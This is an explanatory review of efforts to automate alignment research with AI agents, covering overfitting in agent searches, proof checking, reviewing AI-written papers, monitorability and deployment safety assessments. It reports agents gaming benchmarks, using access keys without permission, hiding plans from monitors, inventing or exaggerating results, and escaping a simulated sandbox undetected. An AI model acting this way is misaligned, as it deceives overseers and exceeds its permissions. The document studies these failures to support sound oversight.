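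A rough estimate of this effect in the August study assumes four benchmarks of 200 questions each, a starting score of 50%, and an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean. Under these assumptions, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear to close about 9 percentage points more of the gap than it does. This would account for about a third of the 26% result for sycophancy but would hardly change the 82% result for deception. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this effect biases their best scores upwards.

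They also audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of two kinds of misbehaviour. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the improvement came by the middle of the leaderboard, and the low-ranked deception method made the model worse despite a slightly positive benchmark score. Four methods per problem are too few to show whether the later part of the search was wasted, but a developer would be wise to retest several high-scoring methods, not only the winner.

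Choosing the candidate with the best validation score can also mean missing a better one. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments with agents in machine-learning competitions, where choosing the final entry by its hidden test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is a selection effect, because the highest test score is also partly luck.

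### How badly do research agents overfit?

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to look for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, its error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the whole apparent improvement was overfitting.

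Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found almost the opposite. Their Claude agents searched for better models on eight machine-learning tasks, sometimes for several hundred rounds, and the scores they were trying to improve stayed close to the hidden scores. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Each task had at least 5,000 validation examples, whereas the agent in *cua-speedrun* was fitting six models. A developer searching for alignment techniques should therefore count the independent cases behind a score, which may be far fewer than the questions.

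Bertran and colleagues also tested two safeguards. The first was to tell the agent only whether each submission beat the best so far. These agents did as well on the hidden data as agents that saw exact scores. Restricting the feedback also let the researchers limit how far a model's validation score could be from its true value. The error is at most √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)), where N is the number of different feedback sequences that could have led to the model, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements, 5,000 examples and 95% confidence overall, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

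For the second safeguard, a fresh agent had to rebuild the winning strategy using only a very short description and the training data. With a description of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, it matched the original at 38 of 41 stages. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, which inflated the score by more than 10% at 38 of 102 stages. Fresh agents given 128-token descriptions reproduced none of the 38 inflated results, but they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

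Rebuilding a method from a description exposes gains that depend on particular test examples. It wouldn't have exposed the April shortcut on mathematics, because "choose the most common answer" is a very short description and works just as well when rebuilt. A developer needs to test the method on new datasets to catch that kind of shortcut.

### Side effects that slip through

A technique that reduces one kind of misbehaviour can harm the model in other ways. Chen and colleagues tested every method on general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and following instructions (200). They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

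With so few questions, each interval extends about 5 to 7 points either side of the score. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are roughly 11 to 13 points apart, so smaller drops pass the check. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases that Chen and colleagues report, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and mathematics fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking case. All of these methods passed. If the results were independent, ten falls out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times, so the loss is almost certainly real. Chen and colleagues first described general capability as preserved, then changed this to "largely preserving" in the revised version of the study.

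A better check would start from the largest acceptable loss, for example 3 points, and require evidence that the real loss is smaller. If both models score around 60%, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes about 2,000 questions, or fewer if the analysis compares the models' answers question by question. This would be slow for 150 methods, but a developer only needs to do it for the finalists.

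Refusing requests is another side effect, and it is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Chen and colleagues ran a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, scoring ten kinds of misbehaviour together. The best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another method scored 48.0 but was rejected because its model refused too many harmless requests, as were 69 of the 73 rejected models. In the single-benchmark experiment on jailbreaks, the refusal check rejected models that answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. Without this check, both searches would have rewarded the agents for making a less useful model.

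### Agents that break the rules

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents that had to improve a model sometimes trained it on the test questions, or downloaded and submitted a model that someone else had already trained. Some found access keys and used them without permission to generate data. Unlike a shortcut in a dataset, this behaviour breaks an explicit rule, and a developer can look for it in the record of the agent's actions.

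After the August searches, a monitor read the complete record of each attempt, including the agents' written reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent deliberately exploited the selection effect by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported method.

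The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The rate of cheating among the highest-scoring methods also matters more than the overall rate. If cheating raises scores, even a rare cheat has a good chance of ranking at the top, so a developer should examine the leading methods much more closely than the rest.

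### From small models to the model people will use

Small models make it practical to search for new techniques, but a technique found this way may depend on something particular to those models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the April methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method compares the weak model's labels with the strong model's untrained preferences, estimates which labels are probably wrong, and corrects them before training. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. As the researchers measured them, Sonnet 4's untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

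Anthropic's summary calls the method used in the trial the agents' most effective, but the full account gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial therefore does not show whether the higher-scoring method would have worked. The researchers suspect that a better way of measuring the preferences might have helped. Until someone shows that it does, the evidence for the tested method is limited to the small models.

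In a more successful trial from the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8.

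This is the strongest evidence so far that a technique found by agents can work on a large commercial model, but the test was weaker than in the main experiments. The 65% is the best of about 50 scores on the Petri audits, which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and Chen and colleagues report no separate hidden test. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure, but the trial measured only ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the usual procedure has to deal with many more. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

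### An order for the checks

The two studies suggest the following procedure.

Before the search:

1. Write down what the technique should improve, how much improvement would be useful, and the largest acceptable loss of other abilities. Measure the starting model and the best existing technique.
2. Choose several benchmarks from different sources for the agents to work on. Add a check for the easiest way to cheat them, such as refusing every request.
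3. Set aside two more tests, one for choosing among the finalists and one for judging the winner. Their questions and answers should come from sources that the search doesn't use.

During the search:

4. Store the labels and both reserved tests where the agents can't read them, and let a separate program do the scoring. Tell the agents only whether a submission beat the best so far, if that is enough for them to make progress.
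5. Freeze a description of each method before training, and check the code against it.
6. Keep a record of every attempt, including the failures. Without the number of attempts, nobody can estimate the selection effect.

After the search:

7. Read the code and the full records of the leading methods, and remove any that broke the rules.
8. Have a person or a fresh agent rebuild each remaining method from its description, with new random seeds. Use the first reserved test to choose a winner.
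9. Run the winner on the second reserved test, and report this score instead of the one from the search. *FML-bench* (2026) measures overfitting by subtracting the improvement on the test data from the improvement on the validation data. A positive result suggests overfitting, while a negative one may only mean that the test was harder.
10. Audit the winner in open-ended conversations, and repeat the capability checks with enough questions to detect the loss ruled out in step 1.

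At the scale of use:

11. Train the model that people will actually use, or one as close to it as possible, with the real data and training system. Train a second copy with the existing technique and compare the two on fresh questions.
12. Repeat the safety and capability tests after any later training, which may undo the improvement.

If the winner fails in step 9, the developer can go back to searching but will need a new final test. Testing one finalist after another on the old test would turn it into another benchmark to select on. Because a final test can give only one unbiased result, the developer also has to remove methods that broke the rules in step 7, before they use up the test. The later steps take a lot of resources for each method, but they apply to one winner or a few finalists instead of 150 candidates. They matter most when the technique is a way of supervising other models,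 because its errors can then enter everything those models learn.

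## Checking experiments, proofs and arguments written by AI

People can test a training technique on a benchmark. Alignment researchers also produce experimental findings, proofs and arguments, and no single score settles whether those are right. Carlsmith sorts research by what people can use to check it:

- In "number go up" research, everyone agrees in advance on a measurement, such as how well a model predicts internet text, and the work succeeds if the measurement improves.
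- In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith puts mathematics here too, because mathematicians are good at checking proofs even without a computer.
- In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting work like this.

For Carlsmith, whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it when they have to judge it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. He does count the 2018 papers that proposed debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, although researchers have since found ways to test much of what those papers proposed.

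A lot of alignment research is normal science. One of Carlsmith's examples is an experiment in which training models to write insecure code also made them misaligned in other ways. He expects people to check this kind of work by AI about as well as they check biology or physics, where experts have often reached agreement. He is much less confident that people can check threat models, overall strategies and safety cases, since they have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone.

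Some readers objected that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking, such as noticing that an experiment doesn't measure what its authors think it does. Carlsmith agrees, but says that other people can usually test such a thought once someone has had it.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Suppose some professors have written a textbook on string theory, and you want to know whether it's accurate. You could read it and try to follow the claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. Or you could look into the professors' reputations and how the book was reviewed, which is process-focused evaluation.

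Most real judgements mix the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a false story that good. Suppose half of all truthful suspects could give such an account, but only one in a hundred liars could. Hearing it would then multiply the odds that Bob is telling the truth by 50. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent the story as easily as remember it, and hearing it wouldn't change the odds.

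A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch every honest mistake and still miss a bug that the employee hid on purpose. The review works as long as the manager has good reason to think that the employee isn't hiding bugs. Researchers usually assume that a colleague hasn't hidden errors in a paper. If they review an AI system's paper in the same way, they need separate evidence that the system was trying to get the right answer.

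Some of that evidence can come from easier tasks. If people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results give them some reason to trust its answers at level 3. They can also examine the model's written reasoning or its internal workings. The test on easier problems does not work if the model is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), because it could behave well wherever it expects people to check.

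### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker removes the need to trust a proof's author. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel then applies fixed rules to check that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from those definitions and axioms, even if the proof is thousands of lines long and its author meant to deceive. A reviewer still has to confirm that the author hasn't added convenient axioms or left placeholders for missing steps.

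In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

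The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree d has variables that are each +1 or −1, values that always lie between 0 and 1, and variance at least ε, then some variable has influence at least (ε/d)^c, where c is a constant. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value tends to change when that variable flips. The conjecture matters because it would imply that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

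Deriving the claim about quantum computers from the statement about polynomials takes further theorems, including one that connects the number of reads to the degree of a polynomial. A certificate for the statement about polynomials covers the claim about quantum computers only if someone has formalised those theorems too. This is a small worry here, because specialists had agreed on the statement and its consequences long before anyone could prove it.

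In alignment research, the statement itself is often new, and it may not mean what people think it means. Suppose an AI system proves this theorem about a monitor:

```
for every action a:
    if severity(a) > 10, then the monitor blocks a
```

If severity runs from 0 to 10, no action ever meets the condition. The theorem is then true even of a monitor that approves everything, and Lean would accept the proof. A reviewer can look for this kind of mistake by asking whether an obviously bad system would satisfy the statement, and by trying the definitions on a few familiar cases. Lean can't do these checks, but they take a reviewer much less work than reading the proof.

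The assumptions also need checking. Lean could verify that the conclusions of the debate theorems follow from assumptions such as perfect play and stable arguments, and it would probably have exposed the error in the early version of the prover-estimator paper. But it couldn't establish whether arguments about real safety questions are stable or whether a trained model plays well enough, so those assumptions need to be tested by experiment.

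### Comparing a paper with its records

When an AI agent runs an experiment, it usually leaves a record of its commands, code and results. Reviewers can therefore check more than they could with most papers by people. Different checks catch different problems:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each number in the paper to a logged run | Invented results, runs left out | Mistakes in the code |
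| Read the code | Wrong data, faulty scoring, unfair comparisons | A badly chosen experiment |
| Rebuild the experiment from the paper | Bugs, missing details, lucky results | A measurement of the wrong thing |
| Measure the same effect another way | A measurement of the wrong thing | Faults that both measurements share |

Tracing a paper's numbers back to the records of the work takes little work and can catch many problems. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up an earlier paper, along with conditions that any good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, on subjects from plasma physics to quantum computing. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. None of the 135 met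 all the scientists' conditions.

In a test by Epoch AI, a research group, agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. The test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, though they already knew about the human method.

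Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had a measured result to compare with the write-ups. The exaggeration would have been much harder to spot from the write-ups alone. A reviewer should therefore write down what the results support before reading the agent's conclusion.

An accurately reported experiment can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a paper reports that a new technique stops a model from cheating on its tasks, and the evidence is that the model's written reasoning no longer mentions plans to cheat. Rerunning the experiment would give the same result. But a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, found that training against bad intentions in a model's reasoning can hide the cheating without removing it. To detect hidden cheating, a reviewer would have to check how often the model still cheats on its tasks.

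### Accurate records and a bad paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two papers that would have passed most checks of the records but were still poor research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

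An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues read the record of the model's calls and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. If anything, the agents were quick to give up attractive claims. In the persona study, a comparison with a rival method given the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent reported this.

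The agents' conclusions were the weak point of their work. The agent working on tables tried a few possible warning signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and tested it on personality traits that it seemed to have picked by hand. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

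To find these problems, a reviewer had to ask which other explanations the experiments left open, and whether the examples were typical of the cases the conclusion covered. Answering those questions takes someone who knows the subject, and the original authors had spent months on it. Tracing numbers and rerunning code wouldn't have exposed the problems.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing could work, which was essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the stricter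 reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models.

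Ordinary peer review isn't reliable enough to replace other checks on AI-written papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers can also use AI to write and submit many papers. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can then advertise that one.

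### Judging research proposals

Before anyone runs an experiment, somebody has to decide that it's worth running. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can make this decision the way experienced safety researchers do. They built the benchmark as follows:

1. They collected 93 research proposals by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. After editing, they had 45 questions.
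2. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals in answer to those questions, three for each.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, at first alone.
4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores and said how confident they were.
5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

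This left 92 pairs involving 50 proposals. To see whether the preferences meant anything, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion:

| Preferences | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any level of confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any level of confidence | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
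| After discussion, strong confidence, at least two points apart | 83% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |

The first four rows compare proposals written for the same question, and the 83% comes from only 19 comparisons. The final benchmark also includes pairs from different questions, for which Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people. Discussion improved agreement only when researchers felt sure afterward.

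In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but not the other two kinds of disagreement.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance. So far, models that are much better at other tasks haven't been noticeably better at this one.

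The models erred by paying a lot of attention to how well a proposal answered its question, even though they had the same instructions as the researchers not to worry much about this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, but its overall score of 60% means it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

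If a developer used such verdicts as a training signal, the model being trained would probably learn to write proposals that closely echo the question, because the mistakes aren't random. A research manager choosing one project has the simpler problem that the advice is wrong 40% of the time.

Critics said that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens, or word fragments, before answering. The comparison was also uneven because the researchers talked to each other and the models didn't. Without the discussion and the filtering, the researchers hardly agreed more than chance either. It would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had briefly discussed the proposals and felt sure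 of their view.

The labels also contain mistakes. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 77% agreement means that p is about 87%. Under these assumptions, a judge that was always right would match the labels only about 87% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the researchers preferred the ones that would have worked.

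### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike's plan to pick the best of many AI-generated ideas depends on ideas being easier to judge than to produce. A strong version of this claim is that people could reject nearly every bad proposal without help, which Leike thinks is probably false. He relies on a weaker version, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they could write them with the same assistance.

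Accepting bad proposals is a greater danger than rejecting some good ones, because agents can always write more. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 proposals are right, and reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. They will accept 90 right proposals and 999 wrong ones, so only about 8% of what they accept is right. If they instead accept one in 10,000 of the wrong ones, they will accept about ten wrong proposals, and 90% of what they accept will be right.

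The main objection is that selecting for proposals that convince reviewers also selects for ones that fool them. One critic gave an example in which each proposal is a string of 10,000 bits. If 2²⁰⁰ of these strings would convince a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are right, a convincing proposal picked at random is almost certainly wrong. Asking for even more convincing proposals wouldn't help if the wrong ones can be just as convincing.

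Defenders of Leike's plan replied that the same count applies to people. Almost everything a person could write that looks like good alignment research would be wrong, yet people sometimes get it right because they don't pick proposals at random, and the count leaves out how they search. The critic answered that human authors can examine their own reasoning and show it to others. A whole line of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion, but this may not be true of an AI system.

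They also disagreed about which fields alignment resembles. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can often recognise an answer they couldn't have found. The critic thought this was because those fields have precise concepts, which alignment mostly lacks. The defenders said recognising a good definition is also easier than inventing one.

Another sceptic pointed out that cryptographers had to learn what attacks to look for before they could judge a cipher such as AES, the standard for encrypting data. That may have taken far more work than designing the cipher, and they still can't prove that it's secure. People also tend to believe informal arguments with hidden flaws. The defenders didn't deny this, but said that judging work can be difficult and still be easier than producing it.

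Reviewers can also overlook what an argument leaves out. People can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer points out, but they have little to check if it reports no gaps. AI help may therefore be better at ruling out bad proposals than at showing that the ones that pass review are sound.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether judging research is easier than producing it. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found faults that the agents couldn't fix, which suggests that judging was easier. On TASTE, models could write proposals but could barely tell which ones researchers would prefer. The answer probably depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith suggests ways to test it even for conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory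 out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.

For a given reviewer, the objection is stronger when a model is trained on the reviewer's verdicts. Training needs many thousands of verdicts, so each review has to be quick, and in a quick review, fooling the reviewer may well be easier than doing good work. Picking the best of 100 ideas from a model that wasn't trained on those verdicts selects much less strongly for ideas that fool the reviewer. People can also spend weeks on one idea while well-informed critics look for flaws, and over that time doing good work may become easier than continuing to fool everyone.

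A research output loses this advantage if it comes from a model trained to get approval from similar reviewers, because the model may already have learned what those reviewers overlook.

### Less evidence in the reasoning

When people can't judge an argument well, they depend more on knowing how the author reached it. For AI systems, much of that knowledge comes from the reasoning they write while they work, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on UK AISI's tests of new models before release. They found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

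One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular information out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures for how often models leave information out without being told to.

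Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor replacement for monitoring its reasoning. In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor looked at their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

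The research record may no longer show why an agent dropped an experiment or chose one interpretation over another. Kirgis and colleagues could trace how their agents gave up on ideas because the agents left a record. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking without writing it down, a reviewer may see only the decision. Reviewers can still rerun an experiment or check a proof in Lean without knowing the author's reasoning, but they have no equivalent check for a conceptual argument, so missing reasoning is a bigger loss there.

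## Combining AI-made results into a decision to deploy

After reviewers have checked each experiment, proof and argument separately, someone still has to combine them into one decision about whether to deploy a model. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argued in May 2026 that this step can go badly wrong even if every paper is sound and no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

The combined judgement, called an overall safety assessment, estimates from all the evidence how likely the next model is to be scheming. It may be a safety case, a risk report, a collection of test results or one person's opinion. To justify deployment, it must show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that of the models given a 1% risk, about one in a hundred would be scheming. A company can't check calibration by counting, because it makes few such decisions and may never learn which models were scheming.

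In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a case where the researchers fail to find a way to align the next model but believe they have succeeded. They set aside the cases where scheming agents sabotage the research, or where the researchers fail and know it.

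### Where human judgement is unreliable

Some tasks have no clear criteria of success but are still easy to supervise. Few people could say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, yet nearly everyone recognises one. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travels through a substance, the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A company may release a dangerous model before later research can correct a similar mistake in assessing it.

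Bowkis and colleagues find three hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research:

- Researchers have to measure the right thing. They can't put a model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Then they have to decide how much the results reveal about the model in real use.
- They have to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.
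- They have to choose which research to do, and decide whether it covers enough ground.

Work that looks routine also involves judgement. An agent searching for a model's weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, interpret what the model does and decide how to report the results. People can check the agent's code without noticing that the agent looked for the wrong behaviours.

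### Why errors in AI-made research may be harder to find

An agent trained on people's flawed judgments about research will probably repeat the flaws. Models already misreport their work on some tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could easily catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

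Research by people contains errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to find:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
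3. Agents with the same parameters and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so a second agent's agreement adds less than a second person's would.
4. Agents can produce far more papers than people can. An assessment that draws on all of them has more hidden connections to miss, and reviewers have less time for each paper.
5. Aligning a very capable system may require arguments that no person can follow.

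These are arguments, not measurements, and some are better supported than others. Experiments support the first. In the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, judges made more mistakes about programs after the model had trained on approval. The second may matter less over time, because reviewers can learn to look for a strange mistake once someone has found it. The fifth concerns systems much more capable than any people have had to assess so far.

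At present, people usually define a score, such as performance gap recovered, and agents develop techniques to raise it. If agents start to design the scores too, errors could spread further, because every technique that other agents develop with a faulty score may have the same fault.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than the ten papers suggest. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how large the difference can be.

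Start at even odds that the model is scheming, and suppose that each favourable paper is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent:

1. The odds start at 1 to 1.
2. Each favourable paper doubles the odds that the model isn't scheming.
3. After ten papers, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.
4. The risk that the model is scheming is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If the assumption is false, every paper will be favourable, whether the model is harmless or scheming. If it is true, a harmless model always gets a favourable paper and a scheming model gets one only half the time, so each favourable paper still doubles the odds that the model is harmless.

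1. If the model is harmless, the probability of ten favourable papers is 1.
2. If the model is scheming, there is a 0.2 chance that the assumption is false, and then all ten papers are favourable. This contributes 0.2.
3. There is a 0.8 chance that the assumption is true. A scheming model then gets ten favourable papers with probability (1/2)¹⁰, which contributes 0.8/1,024, or about 0.0008.
4. The total probability of ten favourable papers for a scheming model is therefore 0.2008.
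5. Because the odds started even, the risk is 0.2008/(1 + 0.2008), or about 17%.

The risk is about 170 times what it would be with independent papers, although every paper may have reported its results accurately. More papers of the same kind hardly help:

| Favourable papers | Risk if independent | Risk if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
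| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

Different kinds of evidence would reduce the risk much more. One further paper of the same strength that doesn't need the assumption would cut the risk from 17% to 9%. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, the risk would be about 5%. If researchers tested the single assumption and found only a 2% chance that it was false, the risk would fall to about 2%.

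Unanimous results can be a warning. Suppose that when the assumption is true, a harmless model gets a favourable paper only 90% of the time and a scheming model 45% of the time. Each paper still doubles the odds that the model is harmless, but even a harmless model would get ten favourable papers out of ten only about 35% of the time. A false assumption would explain that result better, so the risk rises to about 30%.

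Shared assumptions are easy to spot when two papers use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them appear to be. For example, suppose that each of three papers has a 50% chance of being wrong, and that the number of wrong papers is always odd. Learning that one paper is wrong doesn't change the odds for either of the others, so comparing the papers in pairs wouldn't reveal the connection. But the chance that all three are wrong is 25%, twice what it would be if they were independent.

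### Why rewards are less exposed to this problem

Related errors also harm training, for example when a judge mistakes hedging for honesty thousands of times. But each reward applies to its own answer, and the developer doesn't have to combine 100,000 rewards into the probability of a single claim. The developer mainly needs to know which kinds of answer get rewards that are too high, and can learn this by having experts grade a random sample of current answers, even if the errors are related.

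A decision to deploy offers no such sample, so reviewers have to work out how the pieces of evidence depend on one another.

### Why debate and decomposition don't solve it

Scalable oversight can split a hard question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt the current methods would work for an overall safety assessment. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling assume that a person can judge each part correctly, and some parts will still be hard to judge. For example, experts could disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Splitting the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

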